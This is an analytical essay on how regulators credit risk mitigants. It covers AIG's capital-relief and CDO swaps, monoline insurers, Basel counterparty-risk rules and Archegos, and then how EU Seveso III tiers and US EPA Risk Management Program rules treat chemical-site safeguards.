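Elias Habayeb, a senior finance executive at AIG, wrote that the banks had bought the swaps "for regulatory purposes not for credit risk management purposes". His best evidence was that banks ended $54 billion of the swaps, about a seventh of the book, in the first two months of 2008. Basel II, which EU countries adopted from that January, required much less capital for the safest layers, so a bank no longer needed AIG once its supervisor had approved its models. The price of credit protection had been rising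 since July 2007, so most of the swaps they ended were in the money, meaning that similar cover would have cost more to buy elsewhere. One of them covered the company loans with the highest default rate in the book, 5.1%.

The fees fit the same explanation. AIG negotiated them according to how much capital relief a bank would get and how badly the bank needed it, rather than basing them on market prices for credit risk. In December 2007 it charged the German lender Hypo Real Estate 0.30% a year, a high fee that Habayeb attributed to the bank's strong need for relief. For loans with a 100% risk weight, the relief was 6.4% of the amount covered, so a bank paying that fee would pay about 4.7 cents a year for each dollar of capital it freed. The banks also let AIG choose which loans to cover and leave out those it thought might go bad, which a buyer worried about losses would want covered first.

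Habayeb had a reason to argue this way, because the memorandum was meant to support AIG's view that the swaps had lost it almost nothing, which was easier to defend if the buyers did not care about the protection itself. At least one buyer, Danske Bank, described its motives differently. Its chief risk officer said the bank had bought the swaps "to get downside risk protection on our mortgage portfolio" and so reduce its risk-weighted assets, according to The Royal Gazette's *AIG rescue spared banks from $16b raise*, a Bloomberg report. But the cancellations are hard to explain unless capital relief was the main purpose.

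The banks had a partial defence, since Basel I did require too much capital for very safe loans. But a company that buys a mitigant only for the regulatory credit has little reason to ask whether it would work, and wants the cheapest one that meets the eligibility rule. A regulator can test for this by asking whether the company would keep the mitigant if the credit ended.

### What an AIG failure would have cost these banks

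The loans in the European book kept performing. By September 2008, AIG had posted less than $500 million in collateral on these swaps, compared with about $32 billion on its mortgage swaps. But if AIG went bankrupt, the banks would lose the regulatory credit and have to hold full capital against the same healthy loans. The Congressional Oversight Panel published estimates of the amounts at stake as of 1 October 2008.

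| Bank | Loans covered ($ billion) | Estimated capital relief ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO | 56.0 | 3.5 |
| Danske | 32.2 | 2.1 |
| KfW | 30.0 | 1.9 |
| Crédit Logement | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| Calyon | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| BNP Paribas | 23.3 | 1.5 |
| Société Générale | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| Others | 38.9 | 2.4 |
| Total | 249.9 | 16.0 |

These estimates are probably too high. They apply 6.4% relief to every loan, as if each had a 100% risk weight, but Basel I gave home mortgages only 50%. Relief on a mortgage was therefore (50% − 20%) × 8% = 2.4%. Danske told Bloomberg that its relief was about $770 million rather than $2.1 billion, and 2.4% of $32.2 billion is $773 million. If mortgages made up about two-fifths of the whole book, as they did at the end of 2007, total relief would be roughly $12 billion.

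Even $12 billion would have been hard to raise in September 2008. European supervisors might have let the banks fall short of their requirements for a while, and Danske said it would have met its requirements without AIG. Nobody in Washington or New York knew what the supervisors would do. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not asked them because they feared, as an internal draft put it, "shouting 'Fire!' in a crowded theater".

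### The mortgage swaps that brought AIG down

The swaps that ruined AIG covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by pools of other bonds, many of them mortgage-backed. AIG had $72 billion of these swaps at the end of September 2008, and about three-quarters of the CDOs included American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). In late 2005, AIG had decided to stop insuring new subprime CDOs because it thought lending standards had slipped. But it kept the swaps it had already sold, and the managers of some CDOs went on replacing older mortgage bonds with newer, worse ones.

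AIG covered only the safest layer of each CDO. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, the head of AIG Financial Products, told investors that he could not imagine a reasonable scenario of "losing $1 in any of those transactions". But AIG had also agreed to post collateral before any default, in amounts that depended on the CDO's market value and credit rating and on AIG's own credit rating.

As CDO prices fell, AIG recorded losses on its credit default swaps and sent cash collateral to its counterparties. The losses led rating agencies to downgrade AIG, and the downgrades entitled the counterparties to more cash. On 15 September 2008, Standard & Poor's cut AIG's rating to A–, and the next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued AIG with an $85 billion credit line. AIG's first swap loss from an actual default was only $15 million and came in the last quarter of the year, after the rescue.

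Many buyers had similar contracts and demanded collateral at the same time. Collateral is supposed to protect a buyer if the seller fails, but these simultaneous demands helped cause the seller's failure.

AIG had a second large exposure to American housing. Its life insurers lent bonds in return for cash, and AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage-related securities. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, put the losses from this lending at at least $21 billion, and those from the CDO swaps at more than $30 billion. They also tested AIG executives' claim that the mortgage investments were "money good", meaning they would pay in full once markets recovered. By October 2014 some of the securities had suffered permanent write-downs, so AIG's trouble was more than a temporary shortage of cash.

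The banks with CDO swaps faced severe wrong-way risk, because each fall in CDO prices increased what AIG owed them and made it less able to pay. The risk was less obvious for the banks with capital-relief swaps, whose loans had little to do with American housing, but AIG's survival depended on that market. An eligibility rule that compared only the guarantor with the guaranteed loans would probably have missed this risk.

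### The monoline insurers

Monolines were named for their original single line of business, insuring American municipal bonds. A town with a modest credit rating could pay a monoline to guarantee its bonds, which would then trade on the insurer's AAA rating. According to *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a study by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, the monolines moved heavily into CDOs after AIG pulled back. Because of their high ratings, they generally refused to post collateral. Some contracts required it only after several downgrades, when the insurer was least likely to have the cash.

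ACA, the smallest well-known monoline, had only an A rating. In the autumn of 2007 it announced that losses would wipe out its equity, and in late December Standard & Poor's cut its rating to CCC. In June 2008 the agency removed the AAA ratings of the two largest monolines, MBIA and Ambac, which had guaranteed $668 billion and $511 billion of debt. *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*, a Risk.net article, reported that a week before the downgrade it cost 9.6% a year to insure against a default by Ambac's main insurance company. Investors plainly did not believe the AAA rating, but a capital rule based on ratings would have given Ambac's guarantees nearly full credit until the downgrade.

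Most of the banks' losses on monolines were credit valuation adjustments (CVAs), which are amounts a bank deducts from the value of a contract because the other party may not pay. ISDA gives the example of a bank with $5 billion of insured CDOs whose market value falls to $3 billion. The insurance is now worth $2 billion on paper. If the bank thinks the insurer's weakness reduces that value by three-quarters, it deducts $1.5 billion and reports this as a loss, even though the insurer has not defaulted.

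The adjustment can grow very quickly with wrong-way risk. If, at an earlier stage, the CDOs had lost only $500 million and the bank had doubted only 10% of the insurance, the adjustment would have been $50 million. Between the two stages, the insurer's debt to the bank quadruples, but the adjustment rises thirtyfold because the bank also doubts a larger share of the insurance.

ISDA searched the filings of 12 large banks for 2007 to 2010 and found about $54 billion of these charges on monolines. Four banks accounted for $43 billion: Bank of America Merrill Lynch ($15.5 billion), Royal Bank of Scotland ($12 billion), UBS ($7.8 billion) and Citigroup ($7.5 billion). Merrill Lynch's own share, $13.5 billion, was more than a third of its equity at the end of 2006.

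The total is an estimate, because ISDA counted zero for two banks that disclosed no figures, and at the end of 2010 the banks still held $18 billion of adjustments that they might yet recover or write off. ISDA also points out that the banks lost much more on mortgages directly, about $204 billion by Bloomberg's count, and would have lost more still without the insurance. Even so, a bank that relied on the insurance had far less protection than it had counted on. Basel rules apply no haircut to a guarantee that matches the loan, but in 2009 UBS cancelled policies with a paper value of $6.6 billion in return for about $2 billion, or 30 cents on the dollar.

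### Did the protection work, since AIG's counterparties were paid?

The banks that had bought CDO swaps from AIG were paid. In late 2008 Maiden Lane III, a company created by the New York Fed, bought the CDOs behind $62.1 billion of the swaps. It paid the banks $27.1 billion, and they kept about $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already posted, so in total they received the full face value. A defender of credit protection could say that it paid out in full during the worst financial crisis in decades.

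But the money came largely from the government. Besides the $27.1 billion, the Congressional Oversight Panel attributes $22.5 billion of the collateral directly to the rescue. If AIG had gone bankrupt, the banks could have kept the collateral they already held, but they would have been unsecured creditors for the rest. The Panel acknowledges that some might still have done well by holding their CDOs until prices recovered, but that gain would have come from the CDOs, not from AIG. The banks with capital-relief swaps received no such payout, but the rescue kept their contracts in force and so preserved their lower capital requirements.

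The monolines show what could happen without such a rescue. They had insured similar securities and had similarly high ratings, but the government did not bail them out, despite early predictions that it would, and their customers accepted whatever settlements they could get. ISDA, which had reason to defend the market, wrote that the banks' charges would have been much greater if the government had not helped AIG.

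### What the Basel Committee changed

Basel II required capital for the risk that a counterparty would default, but not for the losses a bank suffers when a counterparty becomes less creditworthy, known as credit valuation adjustment (CVA) losses. The Basel Committee (2011) found that roughly two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty risk in the crisis were CVA losses, and the rest came from defaults. Basel III therefore added a capital charge for CVA risk, which the Committee estimated would double the capital required for counterparty risk. Before the charge took effect, the Committee cut the weight for counterparties rated CCC from 18% to 10% because the original figure could be too harsh on long contracts.

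A bank with permission to model its derivatives normally multiplies its average expected exposure by a set factor. The Basel Committee excludes counterparties with identified specific wrong-way risk from this formula and prescribes a different treatment for them. The exclusion is sensible because an average over good and bad times is misleading when the counterparty defaults mainly in bad times.

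In November 2024 the Committee proposed to close another gap. A bank may buy a guarantee for a fixed amount to cover what a counterparty owes it on derivatives, but that debt can grow as markets move. Suppose the guarantee is for $100 million and the debt could later rise to $130 million. Under the existing rules, the bank could treat its whole exposure as a claim on the guarantor and hold no capital against the $30 million excess. The proposal would require capital for the uncovered part.

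### Archegos and the limits of the repair

Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's fortune, provided a test of the new rules in March 2021. It had borrowed heavily to bet on a few technology stocks and held similar positions through several banks. When the stocks fell sharply, the banks demanded more collateral, which Archegos could not provide. The banks lost as much as $10 billion in total, according to Central Banking's *Basel stops short on wrong-way risk*.

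A simple example shows why collateral did not save the banks. Suppose a fund puts up $20 and borrows $80 from a bank to buy $100 of one company's shares. If the price falls by 25% overnight, the bank holds $75 of shares against an $80 loan. The bank asks for more cash, but the fund has none because the shares were all it owned. If other banks have financed the same bet, they all sell at once and push the price down further.

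Banks estimate such losses with a measure called potential future exposure, which is roughly what a counterparty could owe on a very bad day. The Basel Committee notes that one bank's forecast for Archegos was less than a tenth of the actual loss. The campaign group Better Markets identifies the bank as Credit Suisse, and its *Comment Letter BCBS Hedging Counterparty Credit Risk* (2025) puts the forecast at about $500 million and the loss at more than $5 billion. Another bank had projected no collateral shortfall and ended up more than $1 billion short.

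The models went wrong because the banks had treated the client's default and the fall in its shares as separate events. With enough collateral, that assumption produces an exposure close to zero. The Committee acknowledges that banks often also leave general wrong-way risk out of the exposure estimates they use for CVA, so the remedy adopted after 2008 can miss the problem that made the losses so large.

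The Basel Committee responded with its *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1999. Under the guidelines, banks should have a dedicated process for finding wrong-way risk, and should consider economic dependence as well as legal ties. They should also compare their models with what happened at Archegos, and run stress tests in which netting fails or they cannot collect or sell collateral. The stress tests are probably the most useful of these measures, because they make a bank work out its losses without the protection.

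However, all of this is guidance, and none of it directly changes a bank's required capital. Better Markets argues that guidance has failed for 25 years because banks compete for the same clients. It cites a 1999 report in which a group of large banks admitted that it was "very difficult for one or a few institutions to hold the line". Some supervisors may also lack the power to enforce good practice when a bank has broken no rule. Better Markets wants tougher capital rules and limits on gross exposure, meaning the total size of a bank's positions with one client before deducting collateral or offsetting trades. Central Banking reports that experts have warned the guidelines will not prevent another Archegos.

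Better Markets campaigns for stricter regulation, but its main evidence comes from the Committee's own account of Archegos, and its case on this point is strong. A gross limit would be crude because it would restrict a client with offsetting trades as much as one with a single large bet. But it would not depend on estimating how likely the client and its collateral are to fail together, which the banks misjudged with Archegos.

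## Can a safeguard move a chemical site out of the stricter Seveso tier?

A safeguard can almost never move a chemical site out of the stricter tier. Under the EU's chemical-accident law, a site's tier depends on how much dangerous material it holds, with no deduction for the equipment that contains it. In this respect the law resembles the gross limit that Better Markets wants for banks. A company can leave the upper tier by holding less of the material.

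### How the tiers work

Annex I of the Seveso III Directive sets two quantity thresholds for most of the substances and hazard classes it lists. A site enters the lower tier when it reaches the first threshold and the upper tier when it reaches the second. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia, and 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for phosgene, a very poisonous gas.

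A site's tier depends on the largest quantity of dangerous substances present, or likely to be present, at any one time. This includes substances that could foreseeably form if the company lost control of a process. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) states that the directive has no exemption for a site that exceeds a threshold for less than six months, so even a short peak counts. Commission staff worked out the answers with national experts, but they have no official force.

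| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents and limiting their effects | All necessary measures, with proof on request | The same |
| Notifying the authority of substances and quantities | Yes | Yes |
| Written accident-prevention policy | Yes | Yes |
| Safety management system | Full system or other proportionate means | Full system |
| Safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
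| Emergency plans | Not required | One by the company for the site, one by the authorities for the surroundings |
| Public information | Basic facts, permanently available | Also safety advice sent to people at risk |
| Longest normal gap between site visits | Three years | One year |

### Adding up a mixed site

A site may hold several substances without reaching the upper threshold for any of them. The company must then add up fractions:

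q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of each substance and Q is its threshold. If the sum reaches 1 with the upper thresholds, the site is in the upper tier. A similar sum with the lower thresholds determines whether the directive applies at all. The company calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, so it does not count a poison and a merely flammable liquid in the same sum.

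Suppose a site holds 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia, both of which are toxic to breathe:

15/25 + 100/200 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The site is in the upper tier. If the company cuts its chlorine to 10 tonnes, the sum drops to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the site moves to the lower tier.

Now suppose the company keeps all 15 tonnes and installs a better scrubber, a device that washes chlorine out of the air before it leaves the building. Even if the scrubber caught 99% of any leak, the sum would still be 1.1. A small credit for the scrubber would change the result, since counting the 15 tonnes as 12 would bring the sum down to 0.98.

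The Seveso rules treat a limit on stock differently from a scrubber. According to the Seveso Expert Group, the maximum quantity can mean the expected stock, the storage capacity or the amount a permit allows, depending on the kind of site and national practice. Where authorities use the permitted amount, a company with a large tank could presumably leave the stricter tier by accepting a permit for a smaller amount. Such a limit is a rule rather than a piece of equipment, much like an instruction to staff to fill a tank only halfway, but an inspector can check it by reading a gauge.

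### Exceptions within the thresholds

The best-known exception lets a company ignore a quantity of up to 2% of the relevant threshold if the substance is kept where it cannot set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2% of the upper-tier threshold is half a tonne.

Suppose the site with 100 tonnes of ammonia also has 12 tonnes of chlorine in its main store and half a tonne in a separate shed. The full sum is 12.5/25 + 100/200 = 1.0, which just puts the site in the upper tier. If the shed is far enough away, the company may leave out the half-tonne, and the sum drops to 0.98. Distance is a form of passive protection, and here it changes the tier, but only because the site was already on the borderline.

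Packaging can have a larger effect. The Seveso Directive sets a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 200 tonnes for Division 1.4 explosives, a transport class for less dangerous explosives, including many fireworks. If a company unpacks or repacks them, the thresholds fall to 10 and 50 tonnes unless it shows that the hazard still matches the milder class. Packaging therefore lets a site hold up to four times as much before it enters the upper tier. The conditions resemble the eligibility rules in banking. The milder class applies only to the packaging that was assessed, and the company must have the explosives reassessed or retested if the packaging changes.

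The threshold also depends on storage conditions. For many flammable liquids, the upper threshold is 50,000 tonnes at ordinary temperature and pressure but 50 tonnes above their boiling point. The Seveso Expert Group gives the example of a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene in ordinary storage, 10 tonnes under heat and pressure, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The company may treat these as three different substances, so the upper-tier sum is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25. If the strictest threshold applied to all the xylene, the sum would be about 100. The lower sum is not really credit for a safeguard, because cool xylene is less dangerous than boiling xylene even without one.

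Petrol is the clearest case of safeguards affecting a threshold. Petroleum products are often toxic to aquatic life, a hazard class with ordinary lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds of 200 and 500 tonnes, but their own thresholds are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. The Seveso Expert Group explains the higher figures by the highly standardised technology and safety systems used for petrol, and by legislators' wish to keep small petrol stations outside the directive. The whole industry gets this credit, including any station whose own equipment is poor.

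### Excluding a substance across the EU

Article 4 offers a way to remove a substance from the directive altogether. The European Commission must assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a major accident in normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. A member state that thinks a substance qualifies must notify the Commission and supply evidence.

The European Parliament and Council tell the Commission to base its assessment on the substance's physical form, on properties such as how readily it spreads, or on its maximum concentration in a mixture. Where appropriate, the Commission should also consider "the containment and generic packing" of the substance, particularly if other EU law covers them. Because an exclusion applies to every holder of the substance in the EU, it could rest on a standard drum that everyone has to use but hardly on one company's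 double-walled tank. If the Commission is satisfied, it can only propose a change in the law, which Parliament and the Council would then have to pass.

### The site-by-site power that disappeared

The previous EU law, *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), gave national authorities a modest power to give credit to individual sites. If a company showed that particular substances on its site were in a state "incapable of creating a major-accident hazard", the authority could limit the safety report to the remaining hazards.

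The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 June 1998 on harmonised criteria for dispensations* (1998) listed four grounds, any one of which was enough:

- The substance was a solid that could not foreseeably release enough matter or energy to cause a major accident.
- Its packaging or containment, and the quantities involved, meant that the largest release possible "under any circumstances" could not cause one.
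- The quantity was small enough, and far enough from other dangerous substances, that it could neither cause a major accident nor start one elsewhere.
- The substance fell into a hazard class that overstated its danger.

A scrubber would have failed the containment test because the largest possible release happens when the scrubber is off. A protection passed only if its failure could not lead to a major accident, for example when a company kept a chemical in many small sealed containers. Even then, the company could write a shorter report but did not move to a lower tier, because the criteria did not affect the threshold quantities. Authorities also had to send the Commission a list of these sites, with reasons.

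The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) would have allowed exemptions both for single sites and for substances across the EU, with criteria based on those of 1998. A committee of the European Parliament wrote the 1998 criteria into its own draft. But the directive that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2012 contains only the EU-wide procedure. Its table matching old provisions to new ones lists no equivalent for the old power to shorten safety reports, which ended when the old directive expired in June 2015.

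### Where safeguards do count

The scrubber matters most in the safety report, where the company must describe its possible major accidents and map the areas they could affect. Annex II also requires a description of equipment that limits the consequences, such as gas detectors, water sprays, shut-off valves and vessels that catch spills. It has no equivalent of the Basel haircuts, so no EU-wide table sets how much credit a water spray earns. Unless national law is stricter, a company may describe the conditions in which each accident would occur instead of giving its probability.

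The authority examines the report and sends the company its conclusions. In either tier, it must prohibit the use of all or part of a site if the measures to prevent or limit accidents are "seriously deficient". This power enforces the company's duty to take such measures but gives no regulatory credit for them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) records that nine countries used it at 67 sites, or 0.6% of the total, between 2019 and 2022.

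Safeguards can still bring a site some relief. An authority may decide, on the basis of the safety report, that an upper-tier site needs no emergency plan for its surroundings. It must give reasons, and the most common one is that the effects of an accident would not reach beyond the site boundary. Good containment could help a company show this. But public authorities write these plans, so the waiver probably saves them more work than it saves the company.

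Less frequent inspection is a more useful reward. An authority can depart from the normal intervals if it bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards at its sites. The appraisal must take into account each site's potential effects on people and the environment, and its record of compliance. The authority may therefore visit well-run sites less often and badly run ones more often. The Basel rule on margin disputes also ties a company's treatment to its record, but here the authority decides the weighting.

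In 2022 the directive applied to 11,059 sites in the 27 member states, about a third of them in Germany. Upper-tier sites made up 43%. On average over the four years to 2022, authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous four years. Over the same four years, they inspected an average of 86% of lower-tier sites at least once every three years. The European Commission reports that the remaining upper-tier sites were in programmes based on systematic appraisal, and several countries said the pandemic had made their inspections less frequent. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many sites received fewer visits because they were well protected.

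Safeguards also affect what others may build near a site. Authorities must keep appropriate distances between dangerous sites and homes. For existing sites, they must also take account of the need for additional technical measures to keep the risk to people from growing. The directive lets each country choose its method.

### How France credits a safety barrier

Under a French ministerial order of 29 September 2005, a company estimating the probability of an accident may count a safety measure only if the measure is effective, acts quickly enough for the accident it is meant to stop, and is tested and maintained so that it stays effective and quick enough. For the chlorine scrubber, the company would have to show that the scrubber can absorb the largest leak it is meant to handle and that it starts before the gas escapes from the building. The company would also need a programme for testing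 the fans and the washing liquid.

The company then places each possible accident in a matrix with five classes of severity, based on how many people outside the site it could harm, and five classes of probability. The lowest probability class, E, is for accidents with a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the next two classes each cover a tenfold range above that. Under an environment ministry circular of 10 May 2010, authorities should presume that the risk in some cells is too high to authorise a new plant. In other cells, the company must show that it has adopted every further measure whose cost is not out of proportion to the benefit. In the rest, it doesn't have to do anything more.

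Suppose an accident in the second-highest severity class has a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is too high for a new plant. The company adds a barrier that passes the three tests and fails one time in ten. The probability falls to 1 in 20,000, and the accident moves into the middle group of cells. The plant would probably have been refused a permit without the barrier and might now get one, which is a much larger benefit than avoiding a few inspections.

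The circular is stricter when authorities draw up plans that restrict building around upper-tier sites. They may leave a class E accident out of the plan if its low probability depends on a passive measure. Otherwise, the probability must depend on at least two technical measures, and the accident must stay in class E even if the most reliable one fails. A company that relied on an active scrubber alone would get no credit for it in the plan. This is a sensible way to discount a safeguard whose failure rate is uncertain, because an error in the estimate for the best barrier cannot change the outcome. The site stays in the upper tier regardless of the matrix result.

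### Is quantity the right basis?

The main advantage of basing the tier on the hazard, as with other hazard-based rules, is that the tier is easy to check. If safeguards could change the tier, authorities would have to judge them at thousands of sites just to decide which rules apply, and some authorities already struggle with simpler duties. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of the emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier sites in the previous three years.

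Quantity is hard to manipulate, but companies have reason to try. The Seveso Expert Group considered a warehouse with 20 tonnes of highly toxic substances, exactly the upper threshold for their class. The operator claimed that 16 tonnes were in transit and so exempt as part of the transport chain. That would have left 4 tonnes, below the lower threshold of 5, and taken the warehouse out of the directive. The experts rejected the claim because the warehouse existed to store such goods and always had 20 tonnes on site. Such a dispute is still easier to settle than one about a failure rate.

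A company can also legally get below a threshold without making anyone much safer. If it stores half as much chlorine but uses as much as before, it needs twice as many deliveries, each half the size. Some of the risk then moves to road and rail transport, which the directive doesn't cover.

The more basic objection to the tier, as to any rule based on the hazard, is that it does not reward better protection. The cost can also fall on firms that cannot easily afford it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) points out that the quantity of dangerous substances at a site need not match the size of the company, and that storage sites are often small businesses because they need few workers.

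One reply is that companies in both tiers must take all necessary measures anyway, so the tier is not their only reason to install a scrubber. Another is that the rule rewards companies for keeping less chlorine on site, which is the most dependable kind of safety improvement because it limits how much can leak whatever happens to the power supply or the staff.

The most persuasive reply is that a site moved to the lower tier because of a safeguard would escape much of the scrutiny that justified the move. The upper tier's main extra duties are a safety report, emergency plans and more frequent inspections. If a scrubber could move a site into the lower tier, the company would no longer have to show in a safety report that the scrubber works, and inspectors would normally check it less often. If the scrubber then failed, the neighbours might have no emergency plan. By contrast, a bank that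 gets credit for collateral still has to value the collateral regularly.

The accident record does not settle the argument. Countries had reported 62 major accidents for 2019 to 2022, and late reports may raise the number. The European Commission treats the low frequency as evidence that the directive works, but that is weak evidence without comparable figures for sites just below the thresholds.

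The reasons for ignoring safeguards when setting a site's tier do not rule out giving credit for them elsewhere. The 1998 criteria let a company with small, sealed packages submit a shorter report but did not change its tier, emergency plans or inspections. This credit was cautious because it depended on the worst possible release, not on an estimate of how often a device would fail. Its loss seems a pity, because a company whose packaging makes a major accident impossible must now wait for EU law to change for everyone who holds the same substance.

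## Why do US chemical accident rules credit a dike but not a sprinkler in the worst case?

American chemical regulators still give credit site by site, and the credit can move part of a site into a lighter tier. A dike gets credit because it works without power or anyone to start it, whereas a sprinkler may not come on. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted this distinction in its 1996 rules for the Risk Management Program. The program now covers about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, farm suppliers and water treatment plants, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on its latest proposal.

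The US rules, Part 68 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to any process that contains more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. EU rules also use quantity to decide whether a company is covered, but the US rules, unlike the EU's, then base the company's duties partly on how far the effects of an accident would reach.

### The three programs

The EPA assigns each process at a site to one of three programs, so a single factory can have processes in all three. A process that meets the conditions for Program 1 goes there whatever its industry. Of the remaining processes, Program 3 covers those in industries with many serious accidents, such as oil refining, and those already subject to the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. Program 2 covers the rest. A safeguard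 can therefore move a process from Program 3 to Program 1, but not to Program 2.

The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), the notice that announced the rules and the agency's reasons for them, set out these original duties:

| Duty | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident analysis | Worst case | Worst case and alternative scenarios | The same as Program 2 |
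| Five-year accident history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident prevention | Certify that no further measures are needed | Seven elements, including training and maintenance | Twelve elements, including controls on contractors and on changes to the process |
| Emergency response | Coordinate with local responders | Plan and program | Plan and program |

### Two accidents on paper

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2019), a protection is passive only if it works without energy from people, machines or any other source. The two required analyses treat passive and active mitigation differently:

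| | Worst case (section 68.25) | Alternative scenario (section 68.28) |
|---|---|---|
| What escapes | Everything in the largest vessel or pipe | A more likely release, such as a leak from a split hose |
| Weather | Light wind and very stable air, which keep a cloud concentrated | Typical for the site |
| Dike or other passive mitigation | Counts if it would survive and still work | Counts if it would survive and still work |
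| Sprinkler or other active mitigation | Does not count | Counts if it would survive and still work |
| Effect on the program level | Can qualify a process for Program 1 | None |

In both analyses the company calculates the distance to an *endpoint*, the level at which a short exposure should no longer cause serious injury. The endpoint is a set concentration in the air for a toxic gas and a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch for an explosion.

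A dike matters most for toxic liquids. The company must assume that the whole tank spills at once and spreads into a pool 1 centimetre deep, unless something passive contains it. Ten cubic metres of liquid would cover 1,000 square metres. If a dike holds the spill to 100 square metres, the pool has a tenth of the surface area. The company calculates evaporation from that area, so the dike cuts the calculated release to the air by about 90%, and the EPA applies no haircut to that reduction.

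The survival condition is hard to apply because the dike must withstand the event that triggers the release, but under the EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario*, companies need not identify a cause for a toxic release. A dike that would easily hold the contents of a corroded tank might not survive an explosion that tore the tank open. Since a company doesn't have to specify the cause, it can presumably judge its dike against corrosion.

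### Ten thousand pounds of chlorine

A dike does little for chlorine stored under pressure, because the company must assume that all of it escapes as gas over 10 minutes. For a tank holding 10,000 pounds, that is 1,000 pounds a minute. A building around the tank can slow the release, and it counts as passive mitigation because its walls need no power. If the building reduces the flow to the outside air to 55% of the original rate, the release rate becomes 1,000 × 0.55 = 550 pounds a minute.

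| Protection | Quantity assumed (pounds) | Worst-case release (pounds a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Building that lets out 55% | 10,000 | 550 |
| Scrubber that catches 99% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Written rule to keep the tank half full | 5,000 | 500 |
| Written rule and building | 5,000 | 275 |

The scrubber gets no credit in the worst-case scenario, just as it got none in the Seveso tier calculation. It can get limited credit in the alternative scenario. The EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* answers a question from the operator of a wastewater plant whose scrubber is designed to stop any chlorine release from reaching the endpoint off site. The operator may count the scrubber if it would survive the accident and still work, but must still choose a scenario that reaches the endpoint off site if one exists, such as a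 plausible leak that would overwhelm the scrubber.

Even if no scenario reaches beyond the fence, the company must analyse and report one. The result may reassure the neighbours and help the fire service to plan, but it does not change the program level.

### How a wall can lower the program level

To qualify for Program 1, a process must have a worst-case distance shorter than the distance to the nearest public receptor, such as a home, school, office or park. Suppose the worst-case distance for the chlorine tank is 2 miles in the open and 1.5 miles inside its building, and the nearest house is 1.7 miles away. The process meets this condition only if the building is counted.

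If the nearest house were 1 mile away, the same building would leave the process in its old program. The company would report a smaller danger zone, with about 56% of the original area and so probably fewer people in it, but its duties would not change. This all-or-nothing effect makes the credit most useful to isolated sites. It also helps some companies that handle flammable substances, because blast distances are generally shorter than toxic ones. EPA guidance (1999) gives toxic distances of up to 25 miles, and no wall is likely to shrink a danger zone that large enough to fit inside a site's fence.

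Program 1 also requires the company to have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. The process must have had no release in the previous five years that caused a death or injury off site, or that required a response or clean-up in a protected natural area.

During the rulemaking, several companies objected to the accident condition. They argued that a firm may have fixed the cause of an old accident, and that a process whose worst case reaches nobody can't have had a harmful accident. The EPA kept the condition because past accidents offer a "reality check" on the modelling and help verify that passive measures work as intended. An injury beyond the calculated distance would show that there was an error in the calculation.

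A clean accident record is only weak evidence that a dike works, although a bad record is good evidence against it. When the agency refused to use a site's own accident record to choose between Programs 2 and 3, it noted that serious accidents are so rare that even ten years without one may not indicate safe operation.

The EPA's original accident test would also have counted evacuations and orders to stay indoors against a process, even if nobody was hurt. The agency dropped that part after companies pointed out that they and local responders often take such steps as a precaution. It accepted that the test might encourage them to hide releases or take more chances during one. Any regulator that withdraws credit after incidents faces the same problem.

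### The written rule that beats the wall

In the chlorine example, an instruction to keep the tank half full earns more credit than enclosing the tank in a building. The EPA calls such an instruction an *administrative control*, a written procedure used to control a hazard. It doesn't count as passive mitigation, because it works only as long as people follow it. The agency instead counts it earlier, when the company calculates how much the vessel holds.

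The EPA's two reasons, the good record of filling limits and its wish to encourage smaller stocks, don't fully explain the difference in treatment. Some active systems also have good records, and the agency could want to encourage scrubbers too. The rules also let a company assume in the worst case that staff obey the filling limit, but list overfilling a vessel among the accidents it should consider for its milder alternative scenario.

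A better defence of the exception is that a filling limit takes effect before the accident begins, whereas a sprinkler has to start during it, possibly in a fire or a power cut, and nobody can be sure beforehand that it will. A tank that is half full when it bursts can release only half its capacity. Operators can still exceed the limit, but the fire that bursts the tank doesn't make that more likely, and an inspector can check the gauge on any day.

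This defence holds only if nothing raises the level during an emergency. Some companies keep a tank half empty so that it can take material from elsewhere in the plant in an emergency. The EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* requires such a company to include in that quantity any amount that staff might add to the tank during an emergency or shutdown. The company may therefore get no credit for keeping that space empty.

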